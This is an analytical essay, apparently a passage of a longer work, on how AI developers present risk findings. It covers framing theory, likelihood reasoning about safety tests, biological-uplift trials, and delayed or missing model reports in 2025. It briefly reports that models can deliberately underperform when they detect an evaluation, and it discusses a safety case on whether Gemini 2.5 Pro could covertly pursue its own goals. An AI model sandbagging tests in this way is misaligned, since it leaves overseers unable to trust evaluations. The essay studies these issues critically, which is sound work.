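# Framing and informing: how AI companies present risk findings about their models

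## What AI companies publish about risk, and the difference between informing and framing

Most of the public evidence about dangers from advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind chooses which dangers to test for, runs most of the tests, and decides which results to publish and how to describe them. A risk disclosure is any public statement by a developer about a danger it found in its own model, from a short blog post to a report of several hundred pages. Some disclosures have alarmed readers and others have calmed them, and critics have accused companies both of exaggerating danger and of playing it down. To judge these accusations, readers have to separate what a company found from how it presented the findings.

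### The documents and their readers

The longest of these documents is usually the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Its core is a set of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Some companies call the same document a model card or a model report. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a review by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, uses "model card" for a document that describes a single model and "system card" for one that covers the whole product, including its other components and the setting in which people use it.

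Model cards vary a great deal in content. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA objected that such differences leave readers unable to tell whether a developer is hiding something or does not know it. *AI Transparency Atlas*, a comparison of 100 model cards from late 2025, found that technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time and safety-critical categories often less than half the time. The biggest developers did better, and the cards for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 had long sections on safety tests.

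A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compared the frameworks of twelve developers. OpenAI's, for example, had a "High" tier for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" tier for abilities that could open new ones. These frameworks rarely set numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power, so whether a model has crossed a threshold depends a good deal on the company's judgement and how it words that judgement.

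Other documents are shorter or have a narrower purpose. Incident reports describe something that went wrong with a model, in testing or in use. Blog posts announce a model or a finding in a page or two. Executives testify before legislators. Listed companies also use annual securities filings to tell investors about risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined 444 sentences from these filings to see how closely the risks firms name match the ones that worry society at large.

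Users want to know whether they can rely on a product, regulators whether they should step in, legislators whether they need a new law, and investors what might cost the company money. Few of them read a system card from end to end. Researchers at UC Berkeley told NTIA that long cards are important but do not serve users or the people a system affects. A typical reader sees a finding only after the testers have written it up, the company has summarized it and a reporter has reduced the summary to a headline, each choosing what to include.

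### What the developer knows and others do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the evidence. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any they offer the public.

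Access to the model would close only part of this gap. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and people seeking evidence from them, including training data, internal documentation, usage logs, and the computing power needed for serious testing. Independent evaluators, outside bodies that test models or investigate incidents and reach their own conclusions, can supply some of what is missing, but usually only with the developer's cooperation.

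The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently learn which internal systems exist or what they can do, and cannot request documents from a developer they do not know the law covers. System cards do not solve this, because companies publish them when they release a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that internal uses with no link to a particular release may go unreported, and suggests a separate report every few months instead.

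Companies have been publishing less by at least one measure. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. But the added companies can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. The most important finding for risk disclosures is that companies tend to publish the results of safety evaluations, but often with too little about the method for outsiders to repeat the test.

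Companies can have good reason to withhold details, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted general insights to go to the public and detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies. But companies can also withhold information for commercial reasons. In one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises to share evaluation results publicly while taking care both to limit security hazards and "to protect commercially sensitive information". A reader who finds a gap in a report cannot tell whether the company left something out for security or commercial reasons.

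### Motives for reassurance and for alarm

Competition gives companies a reason to reassure the public. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people. The workshop participants also thought that, without some protection from liability, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know about a risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies in all industries, found that most acknowledge no AI risks in public, and concluded that those that acknowledge them get little credit and may attract criticism.

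A standard argument in economics holds that sellers should not benefit from staying silent about their products' flaws. If buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, every seller with anything better than the worst to report will disclose it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) contrasts this with what sellers actually do, which is to disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make the product harder to understand. It gives AI as a clear case, because a supplier can highlight favourable test scores and say little about safety limits.

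Haste can distort a risk report much as a motive can. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was criticizing the company's culture, particularly its habit of releasing systems and tightening safeguards as problems emerge, rather than the wording of any report. But people write system cards under these conditions, and a rushed author can leave things out without intending to mislead.

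The pressure on companies to emphasize risk is less well documented, and outsiders mostly infer it from incentives. A finding that a model can do something dangerous also shows that it can do something difficult, so a warning can advertise the model. Warnings can also build support for rules that a rich company could meet more easily than its smaller rivals. A company that presents itself as careful may issue warnings to maintain that reputation. The people who write a warning may also simply be worried, and right to be. Several of these motives can apply to the same document, so a statement may be true even if the company stood to gain from it.

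### Informing, framing and selective emphasis

Informing means giving readers evidence that lets them tell a more dangerous situation from a less dangerous one and judge for themselves. Framing means choosing words, order, comparisons or emphasis that change how readers see the same evidence. A single paragraph can do both. A common form of framing is selective emphasis, in which the writer makes some true findings prominent and leaves others out or puts them in the fine print.

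The idea of framing comes from the study of political news. In defining framing, Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that it "essentially involves selection and salience". A communicator selects some aspects of a situation and makes them easier to notice and remember, for example by placing them first or repeating them. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. What a frame leaves out can guide an audience as much as what it includes. Entman also observed that communicators make these choices consciously or unconsciously.

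Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished two effects that researchers had often treated as one. One is equivalence framing (Druckman's word is "equivalency"), in which the same fact is put in different but logically identical words. The standard example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When one option would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, 72% of respondents chose the certain option. Another group was given the same choice in terms of deaths. When one option meant that 400 people would die for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble.

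In emphasis framing, the speaker draws the audience's attention to some true considerations rather than others. One of Druckman's examples is an old American survey question on whether to let communist reporters into the country. Only 36% said yes when interviewers asked this question first, but 73% said yes when interviewers had already asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question gave people no new information about communist reporters, but it brought fairness to mind.

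Equivalence framing and emphasis framing are both easy to construct for an AI model. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a crime. "The model refused 98% of harmful requests" and "the model helped with 2% of harmful requests" are equivalent frames, and a reader who notices can convert one into the other. Now suppose the company opens by saying that the previous model refused only 90, and mentions in an appendix that the two failures were the two most dangerous requests. This is emphasis framing, and readers can't work out the information in the appendix from the opening sentence.

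When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, its post reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), GPT-4o had been prompted to reason in steps, while the competing models in the comparison had not. Under the same conditions as its competitors, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned the method used for GPT-4o, but readers would have had to know that the other models were tested differently. Chan, who researches evaluations, did not generally attribute such problems to deceit, because model performance is hard even for specialists to know.

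Every report involves some framing, because some material has to come first and some last. Framing is not always harmful. Druckman interpreted the evidence as showing that citizens mostly use frames sensibly, as hints about what matters, with some isolated failures. Druckman also explained that manipulation is hard to prove because one has to know what people would have thought with better information. Experiments on readers of risk statements can supply part of that comparison. For a single document, it is more practical to ask how much evidence the risk statement includes.

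### How much a passed test should change a reader's mind

When a developer announces that a model passed a safety test, the same words can justify a small or large drop in a reader's estimate of the risk, depending on how often unsafe models pass. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be unsafe. If 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones pass, then 760 safe models and 160 unsafe ones pass. About 17% of the passing models are unsafe, so the announcement barely changes the reader's estimate. If only 10% of unsafe models pass, there are 20 unsafe models among the passing ones, still with 760 safe ones, and the chance that a passing model is unsafe drops to about 2.6%.

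The likelihood ratio puts this in one number. It is the probability of the report if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same report if the model is safe. Here it is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, for the weak test and 0.10/0.95, or 0.11, for the strong one. To update, the reader multiplies the odds by it:

odds of danger after the report = odds of danger before the report × likelihood ratio

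A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.21 after the weak test and 0.026 after the strong one. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. This applies to wording too. If a company would describe its safeguards as "robust" whether or not they were, the word has a ratio of 1, even if readers find it reassuring.

Selective emphasis changes the ratio without changing any result. Suppose a company runs five independent versions of the strong test and reports only that the model passed one. An unsafe model has a 41% chance of passing at least one of the five, and a safe model is almost certain to. After such a report, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%, but a reader who believes there was only one test will estimate 2.6%.

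Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the same quantity for the common kind of evaluation in which testers send a model a fixed list of harmful prompts. In the example, the model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If a dangerous model would give a harmful answer once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the dangerous model would fail only once in 1,000 prompts, and the acceptable one again half as often, the ratio is 0.77. For a reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, the first ratio lowers that chance to below 2% and the second lowers it to 16%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones, and the catastrophic failures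 that people worry about most may well be rare.

A longer list helps, but less than a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur considers a campaign of attacks that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as a clean run of roughly 4,400 prompts at the once-in-1,000 rate. If the attackers would break safe and unsafe models equally often, their failure is no evidence of safety, however skilled they are. These calculations assume that the trials are close to independent and that the model behaves in the test as it would in use, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

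In practice, nobody knows the pass rates precisely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to apply this style of reasoning to a published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Two of the six reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They valued the discipline but reported that the outputs were "not directly useful". Looking closely at the evidence did, however, show that what DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples" in support of one premise was only a short paragraph of analogy. The reviewers also thought DeepMind's document was unusually explicit for the field, so this sort of framing appears in careful work too.

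### Steering a rational reader with the truth

A company can influence its readers even if it reports every result honestly and those readers reason perfectly, because it chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. The same calculation applies directly to a company and a regulator.

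Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is 30% likely to be safe, and approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, it approves nothing, and with a perfect test, it approves only the 30% of models that are safe. The company gets more approvals with a less accurate test that passes every safe model and 3 in 7 unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves all 60. It has no reason to refuse, even though it knows how the test works and why the company chose it.

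The regulator also gains nothing from the test. Rejecting every model would have been right 70 times in 100. With the company's test, the regulator correctly approves 30 safe models and rejects 40 unsafe ones, so it is again right 70 times. The test carries information, since a model that fails is certainly unsafe, but the company has designed it so that only the company benefits.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot hide a result once it exists, and that the receiver knows how the test works. A developer that can quietly drop a bad result, or that publishes a pass without saying how often an unsafe model would also pass, has more freedom than the prosecutor did. The company also gains from such a test only if regulators or customers would otherwise reject the model. If they would accept it anyway, even a perfectly honest test can only hurt the company, so it has little commercial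 reason to run one.

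## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats: reading an inconclusive result

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was an early public attempt to measure whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. It tested the uplift from GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can learn little about current models from the result. But the study is useful for learning how to read a safety test that finds no clear effect, and researchers and companies have had to interpret several such tests since.

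### What OpenAI measured and how it summed up

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

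The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students who had GPT-4 used the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. So a difference between experts and students could come from the version they used as well as from the participants' training.

The graders scored accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI saw no clear change in how original the answers were, how long they took or how hard people found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard.

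At the top of its post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and added that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. Bloomberg then reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats, which is a much bigger claim than a small difference in test scores. OpenAI had tested whether people could find and write down information, and it warned that information alone is not enough to build a weapon. It also said nobody yet knew how large a gain in test scores would be dangerous.

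### Significance, power and multiple comparisons

If GPT-4 made no difference, two groups of 25 experts would still get slightly different average scores, because one group would happen to have better biologists or luckier guesses. A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. With that threshold, a study of a model that had no effect would still find a significant difference about one time in 20.

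A large p value can mean that the model has no effect, or that it has one and the study was too small to detect it. The p value is not the probability that the model is harmless. A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Power grows with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and it falls when researchers set a stricter threshold for significance.

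OpenAI had a reason to set a strict threshold for statistical significance. With five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, it could make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce two or three false alarms on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. OpenAI used the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, p must fall below 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole set below 5%.

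This protection makes real effects easier to miss. If a test at the 0.05 threshold would detect an effect 80% of the time, the same test on the same number of people would detect it only about 27% of the time at a threshold of 0.001.

That can be a sensible trade for a new medicine, because a false alarm means giving patients a drug that doesn't work. When the effect is a danger, a false alarm might mean some delay and extra testing for a company, while a miss could mean releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that false negatives were "potentially much more costly than false positives" in evaluations of this kind. It called for better statistical methods in future but reported its own results by the conventional standard.

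### Marcus's objection

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, cited this footnote in criticizing the study. He argued that the study existed to answer one question, whether people are more accurate with the model. The Bonferroni correction, he said, is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one looks interesting. Marcus argued that using it here hid an effect that readers should have heard about, though he assumed this was a mistake rather than deliberate.

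OpenAI had some reason to correct for multiple comparisons, since it had set out to measure five things and accuracy was only one of them. If it had picked total accuracy as the main test after seeing the results, it would have been doing what the correction guards against. Researchers can avoid this problem by preregistering a study, which means recording the main hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. Marcus asked for a follow-up with a single preregistered test, which would have settled the argument.

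OpenAI also published most of what critics needed, including the average gains and the footnote. It named the statistical tests in the appendix, though Marcus said they were missing. In the discussion section, the company said that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, which is a more worrying message than the one in the summary.

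One of Marcus's arguments is weaker than it looks because it treats the results on five tasks as independent. On all five tasks, a larger share of experts scored high with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which happens one time in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

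I think Marcus was right on the main point. Accuracy was the obvious primary measure, and the result on total accuracy belonged in the summary with a note about the correction. The phrase "at most" is also hard to defend. Most readers will take it to mean an upper limit, though OpenAI may have meant only that the uplift was mild if it existed. The study couldn't establish such a limit, because OpenAI said that its sample was large enough to detect "only very large effect sizes".

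### One expert in 25 against four in 25

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten, a level it treated as a sign of increased concern. Marcus noted that on one task, 1 of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached that level, compared with 4 of the 25 who had it. This result can accurately be described as either a fourfold increase or a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

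Five of the 50 experts reached the threshold, four of them in the GPT-4 group. If GPT-4 made no difference, those five would be split between the two groups at random. Under that assumption, Fisher's exact test gives a 2.5% chance that all five would land in the GPT-4 group and a 14.9% chance that exactly four would, which makes 17.4% for a split at least this lopsided. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided splits in the other direction, so p is about 0.35, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

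The effect could still be large. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about half as many successes with GPT-4 as without it to about 33 times as many. That range includes no effect, a fourfold effect and much larger ones. Marcus singled out this task because the gap was striking, which makes it more likely that luck enlarged the gap.

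If the true success rates were 4% without the model and 16% with it, two groups of 25 would give a significant result on this test only about 11% of the time. OpenAI would have needed about 100 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A non-significant result would come up 89% of the time if the fourfold effect were real and almost 100% of the time if it weren't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.89. A reader who thought the fourfold effect was 20% likely should now think it is about 18% likely. For this comparison, a result described as "not statistically significant" sounds reassuring but should hardly change anyone's mind.

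### Eight weeks in a laboratory

OpenAI had tested only whether people could write good answers. For some time afterwards, laboratory trials with a control group were rare and very small. One example is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial, in which the research nonprofit Active Site followed 153 novices for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with some of the safeguards switched off. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus, using materials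 chosen for safety.

The researchers preregistered one main outcome, the completion of three core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% (4 people) completed them, compared with 6.6% (5 people) in the internet group. The p value was 0.759 on a one-sided test for an advantage to the AI group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and one of those differences was close to significant (69% against 55%, p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model built after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

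This trial was also underpowered. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site explained in its public summary that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

The trial was still more informative than OpenAI's study, because it had predictions to compare with the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict what it would find. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group did, so the true rate for that group is unlikely to be above about 13%, which is good reason to reject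 the 27% prediction. There is much less reason to reject the relative effect the forecasters expected, a little more than a doubling, because few novices finished with or without AI, and a doubling of a very low rate is hard to detect in a trial of this size.

The forecasters seem to have interpreted the result roughly correctly. After they learned of it, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

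Active Site's headline reported no significant uplift on the full set of core tasks, but signs of better results on individual ones. It also gave a range for the uplift, from 0.69 to 2.4 times, so readers could see how much remained uncertain. OpenAI's summary had no such range. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, wrote for the evaluation organization METR that the result suggested a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from tests of knowledge. But he warned that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice, and noted that four new frontier models had come out during the trial.

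### Large gains at a computer

In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested novices on computer-based biology problems. The researchers came from two universities, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Novices with access to several models beat novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of problems. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI averaged 41%, compared with 10% for novices without AI and 31% for experts without AI.

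The abstract gives the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the proportion of right answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The gain is large in relative terms, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, objected that the multiplier sounds impressive until readers see the two rates behind it. Readers can't work out those rates from the multiplier alone.

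The 4.16 ratio spread more easily than the accuracy rates behind it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeated that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, rounded the figure to "roughly 4x". On Scale AI's site, Zhang and colleagues said the work showed "a substantial narrowing of the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge".

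A claim about safeguards changed more seriously when it was restated. In the body of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that 89.6% of participants with AI gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". In the abstract, this became 89.6% who "reported little difficulty", and in *From Protocol to Pipette*, nearly 90% who "reported no difficulty". But not mentioning a problem is different from reporting that there was none. Some participants may have had trouble and not written about it, and others may never have asked anything that a safeguard would block.

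The sample was also smaller than the headline suggests. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice work, which made up six of the eight problem sets, and 47 people with technical training did the other two. The ten alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so for most of the problem sets this was not a randomized trial, although *From Protocol to Pipette* called it one. Alternating helps separate the effect of AI from differences between people, but ten people are a small sample to represent novices in general.

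The gains at the computer still stand, and they don't contradict the laboratory trial, because a novice in a laboratory has to carry out a procedure as well as answer hard questions about it. Many readers concluded that a lack of hands-on skill had held the laboratory novices back.

Later evidence complicates that reading. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Active Site's trial to re-examine a planning step that people could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as passing it, but according to the notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice, and newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. If bad advice was part of the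 reason for the null result, a trial with 2026 models could find more uplift.

### A smaller trial with newer models

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the developer Reflection published in November 2026, describes a far smaller trial with newer models. Reflection was preparing to release Beam, a model that anyone can download and modify, and wanted to know whether it would add to the risk from models already available. The company gave ten novices Beam and ten others a rival model, Kimi K3, and asked each to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure within five hours. A specialist then scored the plans.

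Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, with most of the difference coming from one person who scored 56. Reflection stated that the study was not statistically significant and that 20 participants left a lot of uncertainty. It then wrote that, because the sample was small and one score was extreme, the only possible conclusion was that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

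This gets the logic backwards, since a small sample is a reason to draw no conclusion about uplift, including that there is none. Reflection also had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift directly. It used the same data to claim that Beam was slightly safer than Kimi K3, but if the trial was too small to show that Kimi K3 helped anyone, it was also too small to show that Beam helped less.

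Reflection could have made a better argument by pointing out that 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. They gained nothing from the model they used, whatever they would have scored with the internet alone, which is fair evidence that the typical novice gets little from either model in five hours. But the threat comes from the few novices who do unusually well, and one of the ten people who used Kimi K3 did far better than everyone else in the trial. With only ten people, the true share of novices who could do the same might be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

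## The model reports of spring 2025: late publication and unexplained conclusions

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released new leading models and published results on whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Critics complained that some reports came late or not at all, and that the reports combined high test scores with reassuring conclusions without explaining how the scores led to those conclusions.

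### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model in March, a full report in June

Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from March 25, 2025, but at first published nothing about the model's safety testing. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations. It made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A spokesperson told them on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a report because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a campaign group that organized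 a protest over the affair.

Google followed on April 16 with a six-page card, the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported his view that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and now had a policy of holding back results until a model's full release. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

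By May 9 Google had added the missing results to the card. It explained there that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any "critical capability level", its term for an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The new tests supported this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level. In response, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for at least three weeks before Google disclosed this result. Google published a longer report on June 27.

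In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) quoted Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that "as part of our development process" its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But Google told *Time* that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. The reply was true in that the institute did test the model, but most readers would take "development process" to mean the period before release.

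It is less clear that Google broke its promise to publish. The pledges required reports on major models but set no deadline. The lawmakers in effect acknowledged this gap by asking Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to commit to a timetable. Google's position is weaker on a separate promise it made in Seoul, to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing its models. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer.

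### GPT-4.1: no report at all

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and the company's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risks. OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini the same week and concluded that neither had reached its "High" risk level. A weaker model probably hadn't reached it either.

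The argument does not cover how easily people can misuse the model. OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, and the many businesses using GPT-4o needed to know whether their existing safeguards would still work. SplxAI, which sells security testing, set up a financial-advice chatbot and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow misuse when given the same instructions. The testers got better results after spending four or five hours writing new instructions on OpenAI's advice. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, but customers could have used this information on the day of release.

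When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI pointed to its updated safety framework, which concentrates on severe harms, and to a 2023 post in which it said it would prioritize safety testing only for models more powerful than the industry's best. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people can disagree about whether a model like GPT-4.1 needs testing, but he said the company should have been clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment.

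### High scores and reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a broader criticism in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman argued that the companies publish scores that often look strong, then conclude that the model is not too dangerous without explaining why those scores indicate safety or what scores would have changed that conclusion.

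A test can rule out a dangerous ability if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. For instance, a model that can't correct a faulty laboratory procedure on paper is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through a harder one. If the model does well, the test can't rule out the ability. The model might still be safe, because real laboratory work is harder than the test, but the developer has to give another reason for believing so.

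DeepMind's reason was that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. It based this on experts' judgements of the model's answers to open-ended questions, which it did not publish. It published scores only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. The wording of the conclusion also doesn't closely match DeepMind's own threshold, under which a model reaches the critical level if it can "significantly assist" someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. A model could help significantly without helping completely or consistently, and in the same passage Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro was potentially lowering barriers at several stages.

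Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May. It decided that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and switched on stronger safeguards for it. It decided that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern, since Opus 4 might be well above it.

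Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were underestimating their models because of poor elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.21 for an older Claude model, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same one. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that these examples were hand-picked. They can't show how large the problem is overall, but they show that a low score may reflect the testing method as much as the model.

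In a comment under the essay, Stein-Perlman asked what followed from this and answered "I don't know", adding that tests of dangerous capabilities may not matter much. Even if they don't, the companies chose to base their public safety claims on these tests.

### "On the cusp"

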